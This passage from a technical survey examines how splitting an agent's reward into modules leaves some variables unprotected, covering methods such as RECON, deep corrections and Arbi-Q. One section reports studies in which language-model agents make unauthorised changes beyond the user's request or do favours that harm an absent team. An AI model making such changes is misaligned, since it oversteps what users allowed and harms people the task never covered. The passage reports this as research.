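1. Is any variable unowned?
2. Is there a harmful combination of variables that no single scope contains? The modules will miss its cost, as with the wet floor.
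3. Does any module fail to observe a variable that influences its scope? It may need that variable, as the delivery module needs the door.

For the household robot, the first check finds the fish and the papers. The second takes much more work because the robot's eight variables form 28 pairs, and no module's scope contains both variables in any of them. Most pairs are harmless, but the designers have to judge which ones matter. With 20 variables, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

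The table also has no row for anything the designers left out of their model. They could run the first check on a single reward function too, if they had written it as a formula. With modules, the lists are shorter and it is clearer whom to ask about each one.

### Seeing which component drove a choice

Separate values can also help explain a decision. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that ordinary action values combine the factors for and against an action into one number. In the vase example, the delivery module scores both routes equally, so the designers can see that energy alone determined the choice of route.

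MacGlashan and colleagues built this kind of insight into soft actor-critic, a common method for choosing continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. One network learns to choose actions while others estimate their value. In the decomposed version, SAC-D, the value networks have a separate output for each reward component, and the agent improves its policy using the weighted sum of these outputs.

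MacGlashan and colleagues compared the versions on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each. The rewards of these tasks were already sums, so the researchers only had to expose the parts. A naive version did significantly worse than the undivided method. A version with two corrections did slightly better overall, though its scores varied more. One of the corrections, CAGrad, rebalances the updates when the components would change the shared network in conflicting ways. It slows training considerably. On a walking course with obstacles, the undivided method ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26.

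They measure a component's *influence* by how much removing it from the sum changes the direction in which the agent would adjust its action. A component can have a large value but almost no influence if its value is nearly the same for every action. For example, a module that penalises an already broken vase by −10 whatever the robot does would have zero influence.

MacGlashan and colleagues' most relevant demonstration involves a missing variable. In a simulated moon landing, the reward for landing arrives only after the craft has stood still for some time. Nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so it can't tell how close the reward is. Near the end of the episode, predictions for the other reward components matched the actual returns well, but those for the landing component did not. The researchers then added a variable for the time since the craft had stopped. Over the last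 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the actual returns rose from 0.521 to 0.996. Comparing each module's predictions with its returns might also reveal that a delivery module doesn't observe the door.

In another demonstration, the penalty for falling dominated a walking robot's early decisions, and the robot learned to stand still. When the researchers started the penalty at a hundredth of its full weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early in training.

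These methods can only show reward components that exist, so they cannot plot a value or measure an influence for a vase that appears in no reward. The experiments did not include an object that was missing from every reward and that the agent could damage. They also could not test the effect of giving each module a smaller state, because all the components shared the same observations.

### One learner for each need

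*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether separate rewards can make an agent better at its task. The agent moves around a grid and must keep four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, near a set point of 5. All four start at 0.5 and fall by 0.004 per step. Each rises when the agent stands where the matching resource is plentiful, and the four resources are concentrated in different places.

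The undivided agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network. The modular agent had four such networks, one per level, and added up their action values. Each of the four received the same observations as the undivided agent. Each agent had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and learned during a single run of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.5 because that worked best for the undivided agent.

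The undivided agent needed a long initial period of random exploration to do well. The modular agent matched or beat the best undivided ones when that period lasted a single step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest this is because when one module determines the agent's action, the agent goes to places where the other modules would not have led it. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the undivided agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

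The reward formula may explain much of the second result. The undivided agent's reward was the reduction in the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four deviations. Each module's reward was the reduction in its own squared deviation, so the module rewards did not add up to the undivided reward. With the fourth level fixed at 20, its deviation is 15, and 15⁴ = 50,625. Moving another level to its set point from 1 unit away earns that level's module a reward of 1. If the other two levels are already at their set points, the same change earns the undivided agent √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. This assumes that the fixed level stayed in the formula, as the published equation implies. If so, the undivided agent may have neglected the other levels because it earned almost no reward for correcting them.

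A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a variety of environments and with more needs. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies as evidence for keeping objectives separate. But in the 2022 experiment, every regulated level had its own learner. The resources never ran out, and the agent could change only its own position and its four levels, so it could not damage anything in its environment.

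## What if the modules are separate agents and only their joint behaviour does harm?

A warehouse robot that carries a large shelf through a narrow corridor barely inconveniences the people who work there, but if several robots do it at once, nobody can get through. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study harm that arises from such joint behaviour. Each of their robots does its own task well and causes negligible or no side effects when working alone.

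As with the wet floor and the visitor, only the combination does harm, but the warehouse has no arbitrator, and each robot chooses its actions based on its own reward. Adding an arbitrator would not be enough to keep the corridor clear, because no robot's reward depends on whether people can get through. Because the robots are separate, it also isn't obvious which one should change its behaviour once someone adds a penalty for the blockage.

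### The model

Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide the features of the world into local and global. A robot's local features, such as its position, depend on its own actions and affect its own performance. All robots share the global features. Some are static, such as ocean currents, and no robot can change them. Others are dynamic, such as the locations and sizes of the shelves the robots move.

A robot's next state and its task reward depend only on its own state and action, and the overall task reward is the sum of the robots' rewards. Each robot can therefore work out its best policy without knowing anything about the others. (This assumes that robots never get in each other's way, which is a strong assumption for a narrow corridor.)

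The model represents the harm as a joint penalty, R_N(s), which depends only on the dynamic global features and isn't part of any robot's reward. Access to the corridor is unowned if we treat it as a separate variable, because the model also assumes that the side effects don't hinder the tasks. If we instead describe the blockage by the positions of the shelves, it is a harmful combination that no single scope contains.

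### Task first, side effects second

The robots rank their two objectives instead of adding them up. Under this lexicographic ordering, a robot first looks for the actions that are best for its task and considers side effects only to choose among those. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

Exact ties are rare, so a designer can allow some slack, written δ, which is the amount of task reward that the robot may give up to reduce side effects. In each state, the robot keeps every action a for which

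max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where Q₁ is the action value for the task and the maximum runs over all actions a′. Among the actions it keeps, it takes the one with the smallest expected penalty. The factor 1 − γ spreads the slack over time. If the robot gives up (1 − γ)δ at every step, its discounted losses add up to δ.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and δ is 10, so the robot may give up 0.5 of task value in each state. The corridor has a task value of 20, a detour 19.7, and waiting 18. The robot rules out waiting and takes the detour if it has a lower penalty than the corridor. It would rule out waiting even if both other options did serious harm. With a weighted sum, a large enough penalty could outweigh any delivery, but here the robot never gives up more than the slack of 0.5. This limit may be acceptable for a corridor where people have to wait a minute, but not for a fire exit.

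*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) had already used this ordering for a single agent that learns the penalty from human feedback or its own exploration. With several robots, the penalty depends on what they all do together, so a robot can't rank its own actions by penalty without further information.

### How RECON divides the penalty

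Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), gives every robot a penalty of its own. It has four steps:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty that these policies cause together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, a second central component, the blame resolver, divides it among the robots.
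4. Each robot computes a new policy, with its task as the first objective and its share of the penalty as the second.

To divide the penalty, the blame resolver asks how much lower it would have been if one robot had been different in some shared feature that it controls, for example if it had carried a small shelf instead of a large one. Everything else stays the same, including the robot's position, and only states that can really occur count. For robot i, the blame Bᵢ is

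bᵢ(s) = ½ (R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′))

Bᵢ(s) = R_N(s) × bᵢ(s) / Σⱼ bⱼ(s)

Here R* is the highest possible joint penalty, the minimum is taken over the alternatives s′ available to robot i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the current penalty is at its maximum of 10. Robot A could have reduced it to 2, and robot B could not have reduced it at all.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
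|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty it could have achieved | 2 | 10 |
| bᵢ, ignoring ε | ½ (10 + 8) = 9 | ½ (10 + 0) = 5 |
| Blame | 10 × 9/14 ≈ 6.4 | 10 × 5/14 ≈ 3.6 |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian write that the formula penalises robots less if they are already making their best efforts. B receives a smaller penalty than A, but it still receives more than a third of the total for something it could not have improved. This happens because the formula includes R*, which keeps blame from becoming negative when all of a robot's alternatives would have been worse. In a larger fleet, robots like B can end up with most of the blame. If there were nine of them and one A, A's blame would fall to about 1.7, and the nine would share 8.3.

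A penalty that B can't avoid doesn't change B's behaviour, just like the constant penalty for an already broken vase. But the formula holds B's position fixed, and B may be able to avoid the penalty by staying out of the corridor. B might then take a detour, within its slack, because of a blockage that only A could have cleared.

Dividing the penalty among agents also loses information about their combined effect. In the warehouse experiments, a robot's state includes its own position and shelf but not the other robots. Its penalty for carrying a large shelf into the corridor is therefore the same whether the corridor is full or empty. As with the wet floor, no sum of these penalties can represent a harm that begins only when a second robot enters. A robot may also avoid a corridor that it could have used harmlessly.

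Another problem is that blame is calculated from the robots' original policies. If two robots leave one corridor to avoid the penalty, they may meet in another where neither has been penalized. Running RECON again after every change of policy would take a lot of computation, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a model to predict the penalties in new situations from features such as shelf size and the presence of a corridor. One version is also trained on the alternatives considered when assigning blame.

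### How well the division works

Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran simulations in three settings, with five problem instances in each. One was the warehouse. In the second, robots carry chemical samples past coral on the seabed and can damage it if several of them come close. In the third, robots in a kitchen have to keep soup ingredients away from the garbage bins.

They compared RECON with the robots' original policies and with two other methods. A *difference reward* judges each robot by how the joint penalty would change if that robot had been different. A *considerate reward*, adapted from *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), supplements a robot's own reward with a term for the effects on others.

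In fleets of 25, RECON reduced the penalty without changing the policies of most robots, provided that the robots with the most blame changed first. In further tests, which changed half of the robots in each fleet, RECON and its two versions with a prediction model consistently had lower penalties than the other methods, across settings and fleet sizes. Some harm can remain even if every robot changes its policy, because the task takes priority. For 100 robots in the warehouse, RECON took 12.4 minutes to compute, compared with 10.0 for the difference reward and 9.1 for the considerate reward. In the kitchen, RECON took 205 minutes, or 288 with the most elaborate prediction model.

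The simulated penalty does not quite match the corridor example, in which one robot should do little or no harm and the harm should start with the second. For N robots with a harmful feature, the penalty is proportional to log(αN + 1), where α sets how sensitive it is. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose this form because eleven robots block a corridor hardly more than ten do. But it also means that the first robot adds the most to the penalty. With α = 1, the penalty is 0.69 units for one robot and 1.10 for two. The simulations thus show that RECON can divide a shared penalty usefully, but they are a weaker test of harm that only joint behaviour causes.

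The researchers also tested two real robots on a delivery task, on a map where the robots could not avoid every side effect. The table gives the average share of harmful states that the robots encountered. The standard deviations are roughly 5 to 7 percentage points.

| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
| Original policies | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Adapted considerate reward | 46.8% |
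| RECON with prediction model | 10.3% |

The gap between RECON and the rest is large, though it was measured with only two robots on one map. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the considerate reward's poor result to the small number of robots, which lowers the joint penalty and makes each robot less cautious. Their adapted version of the considerate reward uses the part of the joint penalty that falls on the other robots, whereas the original uses others' expected future rewards. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

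All of these results assume that the monitor already has the penalty function, either from its designers or from human feedback. RECON can therefore determine which robots should protect a variable only if someone has already noticed that the variable matters. Suppose the robots also wear down the floor, but the penalty function covers only blocked corridors. If they block no corridor, the joint penalty is zero, RECON stops at the third step, and every robot keeps its original policy.

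### Choosing actions together

A designer can penalise the harmful combination of actions as a whole and let the robots involved decide together, rather than dividing the penalty among individual robots. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to robots that push boxes in separate areas. On some floors, neighbouring robots make a loud noise if they push at the same time.

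Their method starts from an interaction graph, which lists the groups of robots that can do harm together. The joint penalty is the sum of the groups' penalties. Each group learns action values for the combined states and actions of its members, and one member stores the table. At every step, each robot rules out the actions that would reduce its performance on its own task by more than the slack allows and sends the remaining ones to its group. The robots then exchange messages to find the combination of actions with the highest total value over all groups. For example, one robot can pause while its neighbour pushes.

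The wet-floor example required the same repair, which uses more memory. On a five-by-five grid, a robot that is either pushing a box or not has 50 states. With five actions, its own table needs 250 entries, but a joint table for two robots needs 62,500 and one for three needs more than 15 million.

With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects. A simpler method, which divides each group's penalty equally without any communication, removed about 50%, and the robots gave up more of their task reward. In a further comparison, the six coordinating robots used 2.6% of their slack on average, while the robots with equal shares used 9.5%. Equal shares could also put most of the burden on one robot. In a group of four, one robot used 21.6% of its slack and no other used more than 3.5%.

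The largest reduction, 90%, came with seven robots on larger grids, but the coordinating robots used 36% of their slack on average there. In a second setting, robots paint narrow corridors and incur a penalty of 5 when more than one enters, or 10 if a person is nearby. Coordination did better than equal shares in this setting once the slack exceeded 40% of the task's value, although the robots used less than 5%.

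Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of coordination becomes intractable for large problems. The published tests used four to seven robots, while RECON handled 100. The better method probably depends on how many robots it takes to cause harm together. If only neighbouring pairs can do harm, a table for each pair represents the problem exactly. If any ten robots in a fleet of 100 can block a corridor, there are too many groups to give each one a table, and individual penalties may be the best approximation available.

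Neither method searches for unlisted harms. Choudhury and colleagues assume that the interaction graph is given, and a designer who can draw it already knows which robots do harm together. They also assume that the harm is immediate and not catastrophic, and that the human feedback used to learn the penalty contains no errors. Assuming immediate harm would exclude a case where two robots together use up the power for the fish's heater and the fish die hours later.

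### Rewards that include other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't list harmful states at all. They include other people's interests in the agent's reward. A single agent learns, for instance, to prepare a meal in a shared kitchen, and others use the kitchen after it has finished. When the agent ends in state s′, its last reward is

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′),

where r₁ is its own reward and F(s′) measures how much reward the others can expect from that state on. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". F can be the average over a set of possible value functions for the others, or the value for whoever would be worst off. A third version counts losses relative to the initial state but no gains, so it discourages harm without rewarding help.

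In the experiments, the agent's reward drops by 1 with each step. Without the extra term, the agent leaves the fridge open and ruins the food for the next person. With the term, it takes one more step to close the fridge. In another test, the agent has cooked with peanuts and the next person is allergic to them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their method with one based on *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, in which the agent considers only what it could later do itself. That agent, which has no allergy, took one step to clean, and the next person still couldn't cook. The agent using their method took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, which let the next person cook.

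Giving more weight to other agents, through a larger α₂, does not always improve the outcome. In a world where agents collect materials to build boxes, an agent with a small α₂ returned a shared key on its way out, which helped the next agent greatly while the first lost little or no reward. With a large α₂, the first agent also carried materials for the next, and their average reward fell.

The method extends the agent's ownership to any variable that affects the other people's value functions. The household robot would take account of the fish if one of those functions depended on them. The designer has to list people and their goals instead of variables, which may be easier because one person's goals can cover many objects. But an interest that nobody includes, such as an unknown allergy, still has no effect on the agent's choices. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that inaccurate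 value functions can lead to harmful behaviour, and that different people's rewards may have very different scales.

This design does not cover the corridor case. The others act only after the agent has finished, and F depends only on the final state. By then, the robots may have put their shelves down and cleared the corridor, so they would incur no penalty for blocking it for an hour. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies a related penalty to single actions. It averages the losses an action causes, compared with doing nothing, across several imagined value functions. Such a penalty could register a temporary blockage if one of those functions belonged to somebody who needs the corridor now.

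### Do language-model agents have the same gap?

Agents built on large language models also divide their work. A main agent can give parts of a task to subagents that work on the same files, and developers can train one model with a separate reward for each subtask. The proof that damage to an unowned variable carries no penalty does not apply directly to either case, because it assumes that an agent chooses only by the sum of its action values. A language model's behaviour also depends on the text it learned from and on other training, so it may leave an unrelated file alone even if no reward covers that file. Experiments are needed to find out whether the gap appears in these agents.

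For training on subtasks, the arithmetic settles part of the question. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a task several times, and each attempt gets a grade from 1 to 5 on every subtask in a fixed list. They then split the attempt's total reward R among the subtasks in proportion to each grade minus 1. If R is 1 and the grades are 5 and 3, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33. The training compares each share with that subtask's average share across the attempts.

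The shares always add up to R. If the model deletes an unrelated file and R doesn't penalize the deletion, no share does either. If R does penalize it and falls to 0.5 while the grades stay the same, the shares fall to 0.33 and 0.17. The subtask with the better grade then loses twice as much as the other, whether or not it had anything to do with the deletion. So splitting R keeps the penalty but may assign it to the wrong part of the work, much as RECON penalizes robot B.

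Terzolo and colleagues report that task performance improved by 11.5 points on simulated science experiments and 9.8 on a navigation puzzle. Their results on two other benchmarks were within the noise. We can't tell from these gains whether the trained models made more or fewer changes that nobody had asked for.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such changes directly, but in single agents. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 office tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program counts any other change as collateral damage. For example, an agent may answer a customer's email as asked and then comment on a linked internal ticket. The measure doesn't capture how much harm a change did.

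Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, but that includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the goal counted as achieved automatically. Without those requests, the rate was 4.1%. All of these runs would have passed an evaluation that checked only the goal.

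The rate was more than twice as high when the records depended on each other (22.1%) or were spread across several tools (21.0%) as when the target stood alone (9.4%). This fits the idea that an agent is more likely to change something extra when its target is connected to other things. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats the difference as an association, not a causal effect. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents by giving them harmless but underspecified tasks and then running hidden tests for unintended damage.

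Subagents might make the problem worse because they see less. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, note that researchers often see the main advantage of such systems as keeping irrelevant material out of each agent's context. This resembles a module's state abstraction. If the user has told the main agent to leave a file alone, a subagent won't know unless the main agent passes the instruction on.

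Yuan and colleagues found that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task have few links between them, and that a single agent often handles tightly connected work better. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent completed 77.1% of command-line tasks, while three existing multi-agent methods completed between 69.1% and 73.1%. On everyday tasks, the same three methods scored slightly to moderately higher than the single agent. These results concern task scores and the amount of text the models processed, and neither necessarily changes when a subagent alters a file that the task didn't need.

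Two other studies come closer to measuring the effects of dividing the work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave language-model agents separate tasks on shared files. On tasks with a hidden risk, 43.7% of the favours the agents did each other harmed an absent team that no agent's reward covered. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that the share of tasks with harmless instructions that ended in harm rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when the same model worked within multi-agent systems.

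The evidence that subagents leave more variables unprotected is only indirect. SABENCH counts unrequested changes but doesn't compare agents split into subagents with undivided ones. Ding and colleagues make that comparison, but they count a much broader class of harms, many unrelated to variables that the rewards left out.

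## Can a residual term recover what the modules leave out?

If the modules miss part of the overall reward, a designer can leave them as they are and add a term for the difference. This term would prevent the accident with the wet floor and the visitor, because the overall reward contains the −5 that the modules lack. It would not save the vase, because the overall reward doesn't depend on the vase either.

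### Residual rewards and residual values

The reward residual is whatever remains of the overall reward R after subtracting the modules' rewards:

r_R(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σᵢ rᵢ(s, a)

In the wet-floor example, it is the −5 for a visitor on the wet floor, which a third module could supply.

The value residual is the correction that the summed action values need:

δ(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

Here Q* is the action values of the best policy for the overall reward. If every module observes the full state and evaluates that policy, δ is the expected discounted sum of future reward residuals. Otherwise δ must also correct for the modules' own errors, so it can be nonzero even when the module rewards add up exactly to the overall reward.

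One source of such errors is local Q-learning. For the agent that stays put forever instead of going to one of two goals, the modules' values for staying add up to 1.8, but the correct value is 0.9. The value residual for staying is therefore −0.9. Adding it lowers the value of staying to 0.9, which is less than the value of 1 for going to either goal, so the agent no longer waits.

A reduced state can have the same effect. The delivery module didn't observe the kitchen door, so the value residual would have to supply the missing penalty of 10 for shutting it.

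### How deep corrections work

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, by Maxime Bouton and colleagues, describes a way to learn the value residual with a neural network. They borrowed the idea from engineering design, where a cheap, rough simulation plus a learned correction can stand in for an expensive, accurate one. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on each subproblem alone, as if the others did not exist. A car that has to avoid several pedestrians, for example, first learns to avoid one.
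2. Combine the resulting action values with a fixed rule, such as their sum or their minimum. Call the result Q_lo, for "low fidelity".
3. Freeze these networks and train a correction network δ on the full problem, using the full state and the overall reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q_lo + δ, apart from some random exploration.

After each experience, the training moves δ(s, a) toward

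r + γ max [Q_lo(s′, a′) + δ(s′, a′)] − Q_lo(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all next actions a′. This is the ordinary Q-learning target for the whole problem minus the value that the modules already supply. If Q_lo is already correct, the network only has to learn to output zero. If Q_lo is random, learning the correction is as hard as learning the whole task from scratch.

Bouton and colleagues first tested the method on a ten-boat fishery problem adapted from Russell and Zimdars. Each season, a central commissioner decides what proportion of the fish in its region each boat may catch: all, half, 30% or 10%. The remaining fish breed and spread evenly over the regions, so overfishing by one boat hurts every boat. With four options per boat, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint actions.

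The overall reward is the sum of the boats' rewards, so the reward residual is zero and any improvement must come from correcting the values. Always catching 30% scored 12.47, and adding up the values of boats trained alone scored 12.62, hardly better. Adding the correction raised the score to 13.9, compared with 13.7 for a method that trained one network per boat on the full state and the overall reward. Both methods used 160,000 training samples in total. The difference between them is small, but the correction's gain over the uncorrected sum is clearer.

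In the second test, a car approaches a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, and an obstacle hides part of the crosswalk. The car receives 1 for getting across, −1 for a collision and 0 if it takes more than 20 seconds. The modules' rewards don't sum to this overall reward, because each single-pedestrian module counts the same successful crossing. With three pedestrians, the sum is 3 where the overall reward is 1.

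Each method had a million training samples. The correction method used half to train the single-pedestrian network and half to train the correction. The table gives the average crossing time of the fastest policy that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 10.70 s | – |
| Sum of the modules' values | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
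| Minimum of the modules' values | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |

Switching the combination rule from the sum to the minimum saved 0.41 seconds, more than the 0.22 saved by correcting the sum. The correction method is also not guaranteed to converge. Bouton and colleagues warn that the correction could get stuck at a poor solution and, because it starts out random, can make the agent worse early in training.

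### The wet floor and the vase

Both tests measured how well the agent did its task. We can apply the definitions to the two earlier examples to see what a correction would do about side effects.

Once the robot has mopped the hall, the modules assign a value of 2 to opening the door. The correct value is −3, since opening the door takes the total from 2 to −1. A correction network that observes both the floor and the visitor can learn the missing −5, and the robot then leaves the door shut. The designers don't have to know in advance which combination is harmful, as long as the overall reward falls when it occurs. But the network learns from experience, so its training will probably have to include some visitors slipping, preferably in a simulator.

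The residual term is less certain to work with two robots, one mopping and one at the door. The fishery version avoided handling a million joint actions by using a separate correction for each boat, based on the full state and that boat's own action. The total is still a sum with one term per boat, so, like RECON's individual penalties, it can't represent a harm that occurs only when two agents act at the same moment. A single correction for the joint action could represent that harm, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

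In the vase example, the modules' sums of 6 for the short route and 4 for the long one are already correct for the overall reward. The ideal correction is therefore zero on both routes, so the agent still takes the short route and breaks the vase.

An accurate correction can even remove protection that the vase had by accident. Suppose the energy module overestimates the effort of the short route, so that the route's sum is 3 instead of 6. The robot then takes the long route, worth 4, and the vase survives. The correction adds the missing 3 to the short route, so the robot takes that route and breaks the vase.

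The result changes if the overall reward subtracts 3 for a broken vase and the designers forgot to include this penalty in any module. The correction for the short route is then −3, which reduces the route's value to 3, so the robot takes the detour. A residual can recover anything the designers lost when they divided the reward, but only if the agent receives the overall reward during training.

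### Getting the missing signal from people

A person watching the robot could still supply a penalty for the vase if nobody has written one. A related method, residual Q-learning, adapts a trained policy to a new reward, ωr + r_R, where r is the old reward, ω its weight and r_R the addition. As *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) explains, the method doesn't need to know r. It starts from a policy that chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one, so its action probabilities already show how the actions compare under r.

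*MEReQ* (2024) handles the case where r_R is also unknown, and infers it from the moments when a person intervenes. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the robot runs until someone presses an emergency stop. In the training data, a step that triggered the stop gets −1 and every other step gets 0. Residual Q-learning then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats until the robot performs acceptably.

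If a person stops the robot just before it reaches the vase, the vase stays whole and the short route is penalized, even though nobody wrote a reward for vases. The penalty must still be large enough to make the detour score higher. If a stop subtracts 1 from the reward and has no other effect on it, the short route is worth 6ω − 1 and the long one 4ω, so the detour scores higher only if ω is below ½.

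Both methods start from a single finished policy, so applying them to a decomposed agent is an extrapolation. They also depend on the person noticing the danger in time. Someone would probably stop a robot that is about to hit a vase, but might not react when it unplugs an aquarium heater, because the fish die hours later.

### An arbitrator with its own reward

Arbi-Q, by Simpkins and Isbell, changes how the arbitrator uses the modules' values but does not correct the values themselves. The arbitrator is a reinforcement learner with its own reward, which represents the agent's overall goal and need not be related to the modules' rewards. At each step, the arbitrator selects a module, and the agent takes the action that module ranks highest. The arbitrator then uses its own reward to learn the value of selecting that module in that state, while every module updates its own values as usual.

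Simpkins and Isbell note that in earlier applications, one team had written all of an agent's modules and could give them comparable reward scales. In their own test, the bunny scored 1 for a step in which it found food, 0 for one in which it met the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. They paused training a hundred times to measure the average score. Multiplying AvoidWolf's reward by ten lowered the score of the agent that added up action values, but not Arbi-Q's.

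In the first bunny example, multiplying AvoidWolf's action values by ten changes the sums to −8.2 for east, 3.6 for north, 2.3 for south and 5.1 for west. The bunny now runs west, away from the food, instead of compromising by going north. Under Arbi-Q, the multiplication makes no difference, because FindFood still ranks east first and AvoidWolf still ranks west first. But the bunny cannot go north at either scale, because neither module ranks north first.

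The comparison also favoured Arbi-Q in one respect, because the score was its arbitrator's reward, which the agent that added up values never received.

A later test was less favourable to Arbi-Q. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) compared several arbitrators in the bunny world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs each. Arbi-Q was again insensitive to the modules' reward scales, but it learned slowly and settled on suboptimal policies. In the bunny world, the predator follows the bunny almost constantly, so giving the food module control risks the bunny's life, but the bunny doesn't collect food while the predator module has control.

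Gupta and colleagues proposed GRACIAS, an arbitrator that learns from the overall reward how much weight, between 0 and 1, to give each module in each state. It then adds up the weighted action values, so it can find compromises such as going north. GRACIAS learned faster than Arbi-Q and scored better in all three domains.

Neither Arbi-Q nor GRACIAS can favor a safer route that every module ranks lower, but a learned correction could. Suppose the arbitrator's own reward includes a large penalty for a broken vase, and the delivery module discounts later arrivals. Where the routes divide, the delivery and energy modules both rank the short route first. Arbi-Q can choose between the modules, but either choice breaks the vase. GRACIAS can change the modules' weights, but because both modules give the long route a lower value, no weights between 0 and 1 can make it score higher, and setting both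 to zero only produces a tie. A correction network trained on the same reward could lower the short route's value directly.

The wet floor raises a similar problem. After mopping, Arbi-Q's arbitrator can learn not to select the door module, which prevents the accident if the mopping module's preferred action is harmless, such as standing still. But the best action might be to put up a warning sign and then let the visitor in. No module gets any reward from a sign, so none proposes it. The first limitation Simpkins and Isbell list for their method is that the best action may be one that no module chooses.

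### Why no arbitration rule is ideal

Arbi-Q follows a proposal by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*. They treated the modules as voters who have to agree on one action, and applied a version of Arrow's theorem, a well-known result about the limits of voting systems. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties that a designer would want from a rule for combining the modules' preferences:

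- *Universality.* The rule works for any set of modules.
- *Unanimity.* If every module prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Whether some third action C is available has no bearing on the choice between A and B.
- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one module's action values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single module always gets its way.

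If the agent has three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. Adding the action values violates scale invariance, as the bunny's run to the west shows. Bhat and colleagues suggested dropping non-dictatorship and putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge, but did not specify how it should decide. Arbi-Q's arbitrator fills that role if we count it as a special module.

The theorem is about conflicts between modules, but the vase breaks when the modules agree. Both modules prefer the short route, so any rule that satisfies unanimity must take it and break the vase. This would include a rule with all five properties, if one could exist. To protect the vase, the agent needs information that is not in the modules' preferences, and it must be able to overrule the modules even when they agree.

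### The cost in state space

The overall reward can depend on any combination of variables, so a component that learns from it may have to observe all of them. This would undo much of the reduction in table size that modules are meant to provide. In the bunny world, each module has 625 states and four actions, so the two tables have 5,000 entries in total. If Arbi-Q's arbitrator observes the full state, its table has an entry for each of the two modules in each of 15,625 states, or 31,250 entries. That is half of what an undivided agent needs, but it raises the modular agent's total from 5,000 to 36,250. Simpkins and Isbell point out that giving the arbitrator a reduced state would help, and that their method may be a poor fit if the agent has about as many modules as actions.

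Deep corrections have a similar drawback. The single-pedestrian network has four inputs, but the correction network needs the same information as the undivided network, which tracks 22 variables. Because neural networks don't need an entry for every state, the drawback is mainly extra training. The crosswalk correction took half a million samples, in addition to the half million for the single-pedestrian network.

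An extra module for a known reward residual can be much smaller than a general correction. For the wet floor, it has to observe the floor, the visitor and whatever influences them, such as the robot's position. The designers can write it only if they already know which combination is harmful. If they don't, a general correction can find the combination, but its network has to observe every variable that might be involved.

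## Can an impact penalty protect variables nobody listed?

A residual term can protect the vase only if the overall reward already covers it or a person steps in. An impact penalty requires neither, because it gives the agent a cost for changing the world at all, whatever the change is. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

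R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ d(s, b)

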